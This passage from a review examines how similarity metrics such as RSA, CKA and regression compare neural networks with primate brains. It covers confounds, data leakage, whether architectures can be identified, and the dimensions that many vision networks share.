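*Back into Plato's Cave* also compared models using ImageNet photographs with detailed captions. When the comparison included only the three directions in which each network's activity varied most, RSA between a vision model and a language model was 0.75. With all directions included, it fell to 0.55. For two vision models or two language models, including all directions lowered RSA by at most 0.02 from its peak. The additional directions were therefore not just noise, because models of the same kind remained similar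 when they were included.

Short captions could explain some of the disagreement, since they rarely mention details such as a car's angle. Captions of about 500 words raised the scores, but the scores still fell on larger sets. On ImageNet, the benefit of longer captions levelled off at 100 to 250 words. These results show that the original evidence concerned coarse similarity. They don't rule out the revised Platonic hypothesis, in which shared information limits alignment, because even a long caption omits much of what a photograph shows.

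The original set also gave each image exactly one caption, although many captions can fit one image and many images can fit one caption. In tests with 11 generated captions per image, or 12 generated images per caption, alignment fell as the number of alternatives grew, even though any caption or image from the right source counted as a match. This drop results partly from the metric, because an image's nearest neighbours may all be other images for the same caption, while the caption's neighbours must be captions for other images. Scores remained stable under a modified metric that lets the number of neighbours vary with how crowded each region is.

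Newer language models don't clearly continue the trend either. The researchers tested 55 models and extended the line fitted to the original ones. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than their average alignment did. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to text prediction. The test used only one family of vision models, DINOv2, so alignment might still rise if language and vision models improved together.

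Brain experiments can't use millions of stimuli. Even in the Natural Scenes Dataset, each person viewed at most 10,000 photographs. A high nearest-neighbour score between a brain and a network may therefore reflect little more than both grouping images into the same broad categories.

### When stimuli make different systems look alike

Two systems can receive a high RSA score even if they respond to different features of the stimuli. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) imagine one system that represents only how surfaces reflect light and another that represents only shape. Balloons and light bulbs are similar in both respects, and dogs differ from them in both. For a set of such objects, the two systems would produce similar dissimilarity tables.

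Dujmović and colleagues demonstrated the problem with recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. They added a small white patch to each image, positioned by category so that categories with dissimilar brain responses had patches far apart. Networks trained on these images relied entirely on the patch and classified at about chance level without it. Yet their RSA scores with the macaque data matched those of a network trained on ordinary photographs, although the macaques had never seen the patches. When the patch positions were unrelated to the brain data, the scores were much lower.

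This result is somewhat artificial because the experimenters used the brain data to place the patches. In a further experiment, they used only the image categories to place a single telltale pixel in each image. They put the pixels for animate things near one another, with those for faces closer together than those for bodies. Networks trained on these images matched human brain data as well as a normally trained network did. Colour, texture or any other feature that follows the same hierarchy could have this effect in ordinary photographs.

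Dujmović and colleagues don't establish that such confounds explain any published match between brains and networks. But the match they describe disappeared when the experimenters removed the patches. Convergence should hold across a wide range of stimuli, so a match that depends on one unusual set is poor evidence for it. That is true even if representations are just patterns of activity, in which case two systems with the same geometry do have similar representations, whatever features produced it.

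### Flexible regression and high dimensionality

Encoding models instead give an advantage to networks with many varied dimensions, because the regression has more to combine when predicting each neuron's response. Testing on held-out stimuli does not remove this advantage. A network could therefore predict a brain area well just because it represents many things, whether or not it represents what the area does.

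The flexibility also makes networks hard to tell apart, even when their architectures differ. The thesis *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) reports that ridge regression barely distinguished between models of 141 neurons in MT, a brain area that responds to motion. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared model-to-brain scores with brain-to-brain scores. By this standard, models had reached the ceiling on linear prediction but not on RSA. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) points out that differently structured representations can also produce equal prediction scores.

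Yamins and Nayebi reject the idea that high dimensionality alone explains why networks match the brain. If any large collection of features would match the brain, they argue, it would be surprising that successive layers match successive stages of the visual system. This counts against the simplest version of that idea, but the order might partly reflect the network's architecture. Whatever a convolutional network has learned, units in its later layers respond to larger parts of the image, as neurons in later visual areas do.

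### Leakage between training and test data

Held-out data protect against overfitting only if they are independent of the training data. fMRI signals change slowly, so two scans taken a few seconds apart are similar whatever the person is reading. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can predict the second from the first without representing the stimulus.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues found this problem in a widely used dataset. People had read passages of three or four sentences, with one scan after each sentence. Earlier studies had divided the sentences at random between training and test sets. Feghhi and colleagues built non-linguistic features that encoded only which sentences came from the same passage and how close together they were. These features predicted brain activity better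 than the language model GPT2-XL. They also accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7 per cent in the other.

The leakage reversed the conclusion about which layers most resemble the brain. GPT2-XL's intermediate layers had the lowest scores with randomly divided sentences, but the highest when Feghhi and colleagues kept each passage together.

The length of a sentence, its position in the passage and fixed representations of its individual words accounted for most of the brain activity that GPT2-XL could still predict. Representations of word senses and sentence structure accounted for a little more. These findings come mainly from one dataset with few sentences. They undermine earlier claims that relied on this dataset, but one small dataset isn't enough to show that language models resemble the brain only in trivial ways.

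Shuffling can also reveal misleading similarity scores in brain data. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports that shuffled fMRI data reproduced most of one alignment score, although some structure specific to the brain remained.

### How scores can hide real similarity

Scores can also be too low. If a network contains several identical copies of a unit and the next layer divides its weights among them, the output is the same as with one copy, but the unit's feature has more influence on the distances between stimuli. Yamins and Nayebi prove that RSA scores can therefore stay well below 1 for two networks that compute the same function.

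In the earlier example of four pictures, replacing the unit for size with nine identical copies would change every distance by the same amount as tripling its activity did, so CKA would again fall to 0.62 and RSA to 0.5.

Yamins and Nayebi propose counting each distinct unit once, with equal weight, before computing RSA. This is feasible for a network but difficult for a brain, because experimenters record only some of the neurons and no two respond identically. Electrodes that happen to reach mostly size-sensitive neurons would have much the same effect as the nine copies.

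*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks trained to report two features of their input, one harder than the other. Training can make one feature dominate the representation even if the network reports both, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) then mostly reflects the dominant feature.

Recording only a small sample of neurons lowers similarity scores, even if the sampling is fair. According to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), CKA falls as the number of recorded neurons decreases. Suppose 1,000 neurons vary equally and independently. On a large set of stimuli, the CKA between the whole population and a random 100 of them would be √(100/1,000), or about 0.32. Real neurons are correlated, so the loss is usually smaller. Using too few stimuli has the opposite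 effect on CKA, making systems look more similar than they are.

### Controls for a convergence study

A convergence study should report how each score compares with a shuffled baseline that repeats every step of the analysis, including the choice of layers. Researchers can also choose the layers on one set of stimuli and compute the score on another. With fMRI, they need to shuffle whole passages or blocks of trials, because shuffling individual scans would destroy the slow changes in the signal and make the chance level look lower than it is. Because of these slow changes, they should also keep neighbouring scans together when they split the data to train and test an encoding model.

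A score above the shuffled baseline may still come from a trivial feature. To check, researchers can fit the brain data with simple properties of the stimuli, such as brightness or sentence length, and measure how much the network adds. Untrained networks are another baseline. But neither baseline would reveal a confound that nobody thought of. Dujmović and colleagues therefore recommend more varied stimuli and experiments that change one feature at a time. A study that uses nearest neighbours should also vary k and the size of the stimulus set.

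Using several metrics helps because they have different weaknesses. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) repeated its analysis with debiased CKA, and the results across brain areas correlated at 0.91 with those from RSA. Researchers should choose their main metric before they see the results, since trying several and reporting the most favourable inflates scores, just as picking the best pair of layers does.

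Finally, researchers need to know what score a real match would receive. They could estimate this by comparing one person's brain with another's, or by taking a random sample of a network's units, adding realistic noise and scoring the sample against the full network. If a sample as small and noisy as the brain recording scores only 0.3 against its own network, a score of 0.3 between the network and the brain is not evidence against convergence.

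## Testing claims about particular architectures

To support a claim that an architecture resembles a brain area, researchers must show that nearly all trained networks with that architecture score well against the area, and better than simple controls do. To support a claim that it resembles the area more than other architectures do, they need networks that differ only in architecture and a metric that can detect the difference. Sound controls are fairly common, but networks that differ only in architecture are harder to find, and the usual metrics sometimes rank a wrong architecture above the right one.

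*Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* compares deep networks with control models as predictors of fMRI responses in areas of the human brain that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places. Several deep networks scored above 0.8 on held-out data, and deep networks did better than a model based on raw pixels and a model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. A trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, also did much better than the same network with random weights. Networks with the same architecture scored higher after training on varied photographs than after training on faces alone, so a claim that convolutional networks resemble the brain has to specify what they were trained on.

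### Brain-prediction leaderboards

Brain-Score, a public set of benchmarks, ranks networks by how well they predict primate brain recordings and behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes several of its tests. The tests for V1 and the next area, V2, use the responses of 102 and 103 neurons to 315 images of textures. Those for two later areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), use responses to 2,560 images, recorded from 88 and 168 electrodes. A linear regression fitted to 90 per cent of the images predicts the responses to the rest.

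Han and colleagues used these recordings to score 11 convolutional networks and four transformers, all trained on ImageNet. The scores hardly differed, with standard deviations of 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT, so a small change in a network's score could move it several places in the ranking.

Neuroscientists have nevertheless drawn conclusions about the brain's design from such rankings, some of which conflict. Han and colleagues cite one study that argued for recurrent connections in the visual system partly because recurrent networks predicted it better. Another found that purely feedforward networks were more brain-like than networks with branching or skip connections, and inferred that feedforward connections were important. In a third, the best predictor of IT responses to faces was a two-dimensional face model that relies on operations neurons have no apparent way to implement.

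V1 was the exception to the narrow spread. The three networks that predicted it best were all VOneNets, convolutional networks whose first stage imitates known properties of V1 neurons, and they significantly outperformed the others. The 15 networks included AlexNet and ResNet50 both with and without this stage, so architecture is a likely cause of the gap. The result is good evidence for a contrastive claim about V1, but it isn't surprising, because the designers based the first stage on what neuroscientists already knew about the area. It also shows that regression can detect some architectural differences.

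### Replacing the brain with a known network

The similar scores in the other areas could mean that the architectures are equally good models of the visual cortex, or that regression can't tell them apart. Recordings from a real brain can't settle this, because nobody knows which architecture is right. Han and colleagues therefore replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. They treated its activations as neural recordings, scored several candidate networks against them, and checked whether the candidate with the same architecture scored highest.

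The candidates were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), the recurrent network CORnet-S, a transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining information across image patches and across features. The candidate with the same architecture as the target usually had different random starting weights. Han and colleagues used 3,200 images of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. Conditions were far better than in a brain experiment, with no noise, many more units than electrodes usually reach, and a candidate that shared the target's architecture.

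With linear regression, the target's own architecture had the highest median score for most layers, but a different architecture scored higher for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. CORnet-S, which is recurrent, was the best match for some layers of ResNet18, so a neuroscientist who relied on these scores would wrongly infer that the target had recurrent connections. This confusion is less surprising because a ResNet whose layers all share the same weights is essentially a recurrent network, although ResNet18's layers don't share weights.

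CKA did better: the right architecture scored highest for every target. Some of the others came close, even when the target was the MLP-Mixer, for which the right candidate had exactly the same weights as the target. The margin was wider when Han and colleagues used all the target's units instead of a sample.

They also found that AlexNet predicted the macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, and sometimes slightly better. The same was true of other networks. The comparison is loose because the two tests differ in noise and in the number of units recorded. But if a network predicts its own architecture no better than it predicts a brain, a better model of the brain may not get a much higher regression score.

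Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, offer a possible reason why one copy of AlexNet predicts another so poorly. In their experiment on zippering, copies of a modified AlexNet seemed to diverge after each nonlinear step. Regression from one copy to another improved substantially when they reversed the nonlinear step before fitting and reapplied it afterwards, so plain regression had understated how alike the copies were.

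### The identifiability index

To measure how clearly a score picks out the right architecture, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

index = (s_right − s_wrong) / (s_right + s_wrong)

Here s_right is the score of the candidate with the right architecture, and s_wrong is the average score of the other candidates. If the right candidate scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. If the others average 0.2, it rises to 0.6. An index of 0 means the right architecture has no advantage.

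A positive index doesn't guarantee a correct identification, because one wrong candidate can outscore the right one even when the wrong candidates' average is lower. Suppose the right candidate scores 0.70, one wrong candidate scores 0.75 and four others score 0.50. The index is 0.12, even though a wrong candidate has the highest score.

The index depended heavily on the images. Photographs from ImageNet, pictures collected from the web and images of synthetic objects all gave higher values than images of texture and noise. The web pictures gave values at least as high as the ImageNet photographs, even though all the target networks were trained on ImageNet, so the stimuli need not resemble the training data exactly. The index also rose with depth, so early layers were the hardest to identify.

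These results raise doubts about the V1 and V2 benchmarks, which use textures. Neuroscientists chose those images to study how V2 differs from V1, and Han and colleagues consider them useful for that purpose but not for comparing networks in general. The small number of images may also have contributed to the low values, since the texture set contained only 135 and the other sets at least 3,000. Researchers can also select stimuli specifically to tell models apart. In simulations, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) identified the right model more often with images chosen to make models disagree than with random ones.

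### Convolution or attention

Neuroscientists want to know about broad features of the brain's architecture, not whether it exactly matches ResNet18. For example, they ask whether the visual cortex does something like convolution or something like a transformer's attention, which gives some image patches more weight than others. Han and colleagues tested this with 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers, leaving out the target's exact architecture. The table shows for how many target layers the average scores of the two kinds of network did not differ significantly.

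| Target | CKA | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 7 | 1 |

Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks overlapped on almost all layers. A researcher who compared one convolutional network with one transformer could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on which two they picked.

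### Adding realistic noise

Real data are noisy, which makes identification harder. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how much harder for a behavioural experiment in which people look at three photographs and choose the odd one out. Their test had three steps:

1. They fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices, using a linear transformation of each network's final representation.
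2. Each fitted network in turn generated artificial choices, with as much random variation as human choices have.
3. They fitted all 20 networks to the artificial choices from scratch and checked which one predicted new choices best.

Guessing would identify the network that generated the choices 5 per cent of the time. With 100,000 artificial choices, the right network came first in fewer than half of the simulations, and even with 4.2 million it came first in fewer than 80 per cent. In a larger set of 30 networks, the best predictor was the same type as the right network (convolutional or transformer) only 70.3 per cent of the time. The errors were systematic. One convolutional network, trained to match images with text, often came first on choices that a different network had generated.

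Avitan and Golan also varied how freely the transformation could alter each representation. More freedom improved predictions of real human choices but made the right network harder to identify. They caution that the problem could be more or less severe for neural data, which consist of many continuous responses instead of single choices. Their simulations were also easier than a real test in one respect, because the right network was always among the candidates, whereas no existing network is the right model of a brain.

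### Metrics that separate architectures better

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, compared 35 vision networks with one another to find out which metrics separate families of networks. The networks included convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids of the two, all trained on ImageNet. For each metric, Wu and colleagues calculated d′, the difference between the average similarity within families and the average similarity between them, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

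| Metric | How it matches two networks | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Compares dissimilarities without fitting | 3.95 |
| Soft matching | Pairs individual units, allowing partial matches | 3.59 |
| Procrustes alignment | Rotates or reflects one representation to fit the other | 3.03 |
| Linear regression | Uses any weighted sums of units | 2.02 |

Wu and colleagues found that the more freely a fitted metric could transform one representation to match another, the less clearly it separated the families. But this ranking of metrics may not hold in other settings, because they used only one late layer from each network and no brain data. In the test of convolution against attention, regression failed to separate the two kinds of network on only 10 layers, while CKA, which is closely related to RSA, failed on 15.

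They also assume that a good metric should separate the families, which would be wrong if the families had converged. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) likewise found that regression-like metrics separate families weakly, and suggests that the information a weighted sum can extract may be more consistent across families than the geometry is. If so, the networks contain similar information but arrange it differently.

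Thobani and colleagues argue that researchers can both predict accurately and tell models apart. They recommend running the regression in both directions, from network to brain and from brain to network. The second direction lowers a network's score if it has features that the brain lacks.

One test used the Natural Scenes Dataset and networks trained under a spatial constraint, which gives the units a map-like layout similar to that of the visual cortex. Regression from network to brain barely distinguished these networks from others without the constraint. Regression from brain to network separated them strongly and gave the best match at a moderate constraint strength, which earlier work had also found to predict the layout of the visual cortex best. This result is not evidence about architecture, because the constraint is part of the training objective. But combining both directions also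 separated two convolutional networks and two transformers more clearly than soft matching did.

The approach is promising, but even a clear separation may be incorrect. Predictions from the brain depend on which neurons or voxels the experimenters recorded, and Thobani and colleagues have not yet worked out how incomplete recordings affect the result.

### Comparing networks with similar training

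In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues published controlled comparisons of many existing networks in *Nature Communications*. Wu and colleagues cite the work as evidence that whether a network is convolutional or a transformer has a negligible effect on its brain alignment, as measured by the usual metrics. They worry that this result reflects the metrics' lack of sensitivity. Bosch and colleagues cite the same work among several studies in which very different networks matched neural data about equally well, particularly when researchers used flexible mappings.

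Existing networks usually differ in how they were trained as well as in architecture. Gokce and Schrimpf therefore trained over 600 networks themselves, using training sets ranging from one image per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of images of objects chosen for their relevance to people. They scored each network on Brain-Score's tests of V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour.

Architecture made a large difference when training data were scarce. The convolutional ResNets and EfficientNets aligned fairly well with the brain even before training, whereas transformers started lower and needed more data to improve. The recurrent CORnet-S scored higher than both groups early on. As the training data increased, these advantages shrank and the architectures ended with similar scores. A claim that one architecture matches the brain better than another could therefore be true of networks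 with little training but no longer hold once the same networks have been trained much more.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Gokce and Schrimpf trained the transformers and one family of convolutional networks with their developers' own recipes and the remaining networks with a common one. They also used linear regression for all the brain areas, so the final agreement between architectures could partly reflect the metric. Their fitted curve for neural alignment levels off at 0.48 of the maximum score, so the architectures converge on a similar level of alignment with the brain, but one that is far from complete.

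According to *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, earlier studies found that a network's architecture often affects its alignment with brains and behaviour less than its training data and objective do. Results for language are less favourable to convergence. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* reports that both architecture and the amount of training significantly affected how well language models predicted brain activity.

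### Evidence on recurrence

Neurons in the visual cortex have many recurrent connections, so recurrence is one of the most plausible candidates for a contrastive claim. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) looked for images on which recurrence should matter most. They tested people, two monkeys and AlexNet on 1,320 images and found 266 "challenge" images that the primates recognized much better than AlexNet did. On 149 control images, the primates and AlexNet did about equally well.

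Kar and colleagues then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex. IT neurons began responding to both kinds of image at the same time, but it took about 145 milliseconds for their activity to indicate which object was in a challenge image, compared with 115 for a control image. The extra 30 milliseconds would allow time for recurrent processing. Showing a scrambled pattern straight after the image, which is thought to disrupt recurrent processing, also impaired recognition of challenge images more than control images. This difference disappeared when the image stayed on the screen for 267 milliseconds.

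AlexNet, which is purely feedforward, explained 44 per cent of the explainable variance in early IT responses but less than 20 per cent in late ones. CORnet, a recurrent network, predicted the late responses better, but so did feedforward networks with more than 20 layers. Kar and colleagues suggest that extra layers serve much the same function as recurrence, since a network that feeds activity back a fixed number of times can be rewritten as a deeper feedforward one.

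The evidence that the brain uses recurrence is therefore stronger than the evidence that recurrence makes networks more like the brain. This experiment's best support for the second claim is that CORnet's first passes predicted early IT responses better than its later passes did, while the later passes predicted late responses better.

More recent results are mixed. In *Empirically Identifying and Computationally Modeling the Brain–Behavior Relationship for Human Scene Categorization*, a recurrent network predicted people's brain activity and reaction times better than a feedforward one. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) compared 15 recurrent and feedforward networks with people who classified cluttered, scrambled or partly hidden objects. To control for size, they built deeper feedforward networks with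 about as many weights as the recurrent ones. Accuracy depended mainly on size, and architecture seemed not to matter even on the hardest images. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones matched people's pattern of confusions less well. These tests measured only behaviour, so they don't rule out that recurrent networks are better at predicting the timing of neural activity.

### What equal scores mean

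Equal scores count more strongly against a contrastive claim when the test was more likely to detect a real difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that architecture has a 0.5 probability of making a real difference, and that the test reports a difference 5 per cent of the time when none exists. If the test would detect a real difference 90 per cent of the time, finding none lowers the probability to about 0.10. If it would detect one only 30 per cent of the time, finding none lowers the probability only to 0.42. Researchers can estimate this sensitivity by replacing the brain with known networks, as Han and colleagues did, and adding as much noise as the real recordings contain.

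Two networks can also have equal scores even though they predict different brain responses well. Bosch and colleagues point out that averages over large parts of the brain or many stimuli can hide such differences. One network might predict responses to animals well and tools badly, and another the reverse. A researcher could check whether the two networks together predict brain responses better than either does alone.

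Anatomical evidence can help distinguish between architectures when similarity scores cannot. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used a simulated larval zebrafish with a fully known neural circuit. An automated search, in which a language model wrote and improved candidate programs, predicted the circuit's activity very accurately. But the most accurate models found without anatomical constraints failed on a new pattern of visual motion and implied the wrong connections. When the researchers supplied a wiring diagram showing which connections existed, the search recovered their signs and approximate strengths. The simulation covered only 36 neural units, and complete wiring diagrams exist for few real brains. Still, the result supports the view of Han and colleagues that researchers should test a model's architecture separately from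 its predictions.

If a sensitive test found that convolutional networks and transformers resembled a brain area equally, it would refute the claim that one kind resembles the area more than the other. The result would not confirm the universal claim, however, because both kinds might resemble the area poorly.

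## Dimensions that networks share with one another and with the brain

Convolutional networks and transformers may get similar scores when compared with a brain area because both contain the same few brain-like dimensions. A single score for a whole network can't show this, so Chen and Bonner tested more than 200,000 dimensions individually, measuring how well other networks predict each one and how well human brain activity predicts it.

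### Two scores for each dimension

Chen and Bonner found the dimensions by principal component analysis, which replaces a layer's units with uncorrelated weighted sums of those units and ranks the sums by how much they vary across images. They computed the weights from about 72,000 photographs, then calculated the sums for another 872 that all eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset had viewed.

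For the universality score, a ridge regression predicts the dimension from the activations of each of the other networks in turn. The score is the median correlation between predicted and true values on held-out images:

universality(d) = median(r₁, r₂, …, r_m)

Here r₁ is the correlation for the first of the m other networks. For the brain similarity score, the regression instead predicts the dimension from about 15,000 voxels of one person's visual cortex, and the score is the average over the eight people.

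Encoding models usually predict the brain from the network, but this analysis predicts each network dimension from the brain. Because each dimension gets its own score, a network gains no advantage from having many extra dimensions. The drawback is that the analysis misses any brain dimension that is absent from every network.

The table shows the three sets of trained networks and how strongly the two scores correlated across dimensions.

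| What varied | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation | After controlling for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 20 copies of ResNet-18 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 image classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Task | 9 copies of ResNet-50, with tasks such as classifying objects or solving jigsaw puzzles | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

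In all three sets, most dimensions scored near 0 on both measures, and a small minority scored high on both. Part of the correlation comes from rank, because the dimensions that vary most also tend to have higher universality. Controlling for rank roughly halved the correlations. The pattern also appeared when Chen and Bonner replaced the regression with the single best-matching unit or voxel.

Another possible explanation is that some dimensions are easy to predict from almost any rich set of features. Each regression was fit on only about 700 images, which may be enough to predict a coarse distinction, such as indoors versus outdoors, but too few to predict a subtle one. Coarse dimensions would then score high on both measures and subtle ones low on both, even if many networks shared the subtle ones. Controlling for rank only partly rules this out, because a dimension can vary a lot without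 being coarse.

### The nearly empty corner

Van Bree describes what each combination of the two scores would mean.

| | Low universality | High universality |
|---|---|---|
| **High brain similarity** | Brain-like dimensions that only a few networks learn | Brain-like dimensions that most networks learn |
| **Low brain similarity** | Dimensions specific to one network and absent from the brain | Dimensions that networks share but the brain lacks |

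If convolution gave networks brain-like dimensions that transformers lack, those dimensions should have appeared in the upper-left corner, but it was nearly empty. Chen and Bonner conclude that architecture and task have a relatively minor role in shaping the brain-like part of a network. Robinson (2025) reports a compatible result for single units, finding that whether specialized, brain-aligned units emerge depends on properties of training, not strictly on architecture.

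The empty corner doesn't rule out every effect of architecture, because two networks could share a dimension but represent it at different strengths, which would change their RSA scores. Chen and Bonner also note that many dimensions have intermediate scores on both measures, and they don't think researchers should stop looking for designs that match the brain better.

With a median, some architecture-specific dimensions could also count as universal. Suppose 12 of the 19 networks were convolutional, and a dimension appeared in all 12 but in no other network. For each of those networks, 11 of the 18 predictors would predict the dimension well, so the median would be high.

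fMRI may miss some brain-like dimensions because a distinction can cancel out among the million or so cells in a voxel. Chen and Bonner adjusted the scores for how well the participants' data agreed, and the pattern stayed much the same, but no adjustment can recover a distinction lost in this way.

### Ten dimensions or fewer

Chen and Bonner then tested how much the shared dimensions contribute to ordinary RSA scores. They used 436 of the images to choose each network's most brain-like layer and the other 436 to compare that layer with the brain. They repeated the comparison after reducing the layer to its ten most universal dimensions, and again with only five. The scores improved slightly in all three trained sets.

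The thousands of other dimensions therefore add almost nothing to the networks' measured similarity to the brain. This is partly because high-variance dimensions dominate RSA scores, and shared dimensions tend to have high variance, although some high-variance dimensions are idiosyncratic. Reducing each network to its ten highest-variance dimensions instead would show whether it matters that a dimension is shared, apart from its variance.

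The result also applies only to the networks' match with the brain. That match rarely reaches the noise ceiling, so the shared dimensions may leave much of the brain's activity unexplained.

### What the shared dimensions encode

In the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions of the second-to-last layer grouped photographs by subject, such as people, animals, food and sports. Chen and Bonner compared the dimensions with the meanings of the photographs' captions, as represented by a language model. The RSA score was 0.37 for the 100 most universal dimensions and 0.00 for the 100 least universal.

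*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, by Florian Mahner, Johannes Roth and colleagues, examined this question with 162 networks and 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. Their method had three steps:

1. For each network, compute a table of similarities among the photographs, again from the second-last layer.
2. Split the table into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a value of zero or more.
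3. Pair the dimensions of every two networks one to one and measure how closely each pair matches, after correcting for chance. A dimension's universality is its average match across all the other networks.

This is a stricter test than regression, because each dimension must match a single counterpart rather than a combination of several. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated decompositions of the same network typically agreed at 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64 per cent of that ceiling.

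Mahner and colleagues asked online participants to look at the photographs with the highest values on a dimension and say what they had in common. Participants found no clear common property in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 per cent grouped photographs by an object or concept, sometimes along with a visual property. A check without human raters gave a similar result. Universality correlated with how well the meanings of the object names predicted a dimension (0.62), but not with how well simple image statistics such as brightness and edges predicted it.

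The same pattern was weaker in earlier layers. A tenth of the way through the networks, raters found a purely conceptual grouping in only 3 per cent of dimensions, though the more universal dimensions were still easier to interpret.

The photographs may favour this result because they show named, everyday objects in equal numbers. Mahner and colleagues also tried to measure agreement within single categories, such as among 12 photographs of one kind of object, but these were too few to distinguish agreement from chance. Networks could therefore represent the difference between dogs and hammers in similar ways but still vary in how they represent the differences among dogs.

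The shared dimensions were also no more important to a network's similarity table than the idiosyncratic ones, since leaving out either kind made the reconstructed table less accurate by about the same amount. Networks that shared only these dimensions would still differ in much of their geometry.

### Which training factors predict sharing

Mahner and colleagues averaged the universality of each network's dimensions and compared networks that differed mainly in one respect.

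| Factor | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers of four kinds | No significant difference |
| Task | 23 copies of ResNet-50 trained on the same images | Large differences, with object and scene classification highest |
| Size of the training set | 12 networks trained on a smaller or larger version of ImageNet | No significant difference |
| Kind of photograph | 4 networks of the same design | 0.056 for faces, 0.086 for scenes, 0.102 and 0.106 for varied objects |
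| Number of weights | All 162 networks | Correlation of 0.08, not significant |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 networks | Correlation of −0.04, not significant |

The conclusion that no single factor accounts for universality is reasonable for the full set of networks but understates the role of the task. When networks trained on different tasks were compared, the type of task explained about 60 per cent of the differences between them. These networks also all had low scores, with averages between 0.05 and 0.12 for each type of task, compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole set. The finding for architecture is also uncertain, because the data are consistent with architecture explaining anywhere from none to 29 per cent of the differences.

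The last two rows fit poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that more capable networks will agree more. They do not directly refute it, because Huh and colleagues ranked networks by performance on many tasks, and ImageNet accuracy measures performance on only one.

Training networks to imitate human judgments increased the sharing of dimensions. Mahner and colleagues compared nine networks before and after further training on human similarity judgments. Universality rose in eight of them, and the average rose from 0.203 to 0.258. The retrained networks also predicted macaque IT activity and human choices better.

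This fits equally well with the idea that networks and brains converge on the structure of the visual world and with the shared-data explanation. If most vision networks already reflect human categories, making one of them more human-like will also bring it closer to the others.

Across all 162 networks, those with higher universality predicted IT activity better (a correlation of 0.74). The more universal half of each network's dimensions was also slightly but consistently better than the other half at predicting which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out. Its predictions were right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the other half and 33 per cent for guessing.

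### Untrained networks

Networks can share dimensions without having learned anything. Chen and Bonner repeated their analysis on 20 copies of ResNet-18 with random weights and found some dimensions shared by all of them. These dimensions arise because even random filters pick up statistical regularities in photographs, such as gradual changes in brightness.

Universality and brain similarity correlated at 0.84 in the untrained networks, more strongly than in any trained set, so the correlation alone is not evidence of learning. The evidence comes from the level of brain similarity, which rose steeply among the most universal dimensions in trained networks but rose gradually and stayed much lower in untrained ones. The most universal untrained dimensions were also almost unrelated to the meanings of captions, with an RSA score of 0.05.

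Mahner and colleagues tested versions of 79 architectures with random weights. Their average universality was 0.223 when compared with one another, about as high as the 0.196 for trained networks. It was only 0.047 when they were compared with trained networks, not far above the 0.030 for random noise. Training seems to replace one set of shared dimensions with another.

Trained networks predicted IT activity better than untrained ones, with an average correlation of 0.355 compared with 0.162. Among untrained networks, universality was unrelated to how well they predicted IT, though it did predict how well they matched human choices of the odd one out. Architecture and image statistics may therefore explain some of the agreement with human behaviour, but they don't explain the match with IT.

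### How far this supports universal convergence

These results are strong evidence that many kinds of vision networks share some dimensions with one another and with the primate visual system. The evidence comes from two quite different methods and includes human fMRI, recordings from macaques and human judgments. It supports the claim of a shared core, at least for networks that process photographs.

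Most of the dimensions that Chen and Bonner examined were idiosyncratic, so agreement between networks is not universal. A defender of convergence could argue that these dimensions are useless leftovers from the random starting weights, a possibility that Chen and Bonner mention, but they could also be distinct strategies that individual networks learned. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

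Chen and Bonner also discarded information about where things are in an image, to focus on which features networks represent. For each feature, they kept only its highest activation anywhere in the image, so a cup to the left of a plate and a cup to its right could produce the same values. However, networks and people treat arrangement differently, as in the experiment with rearranged object parts. Networks might also share a map of the visual field with the brain, which this analysis would miss.

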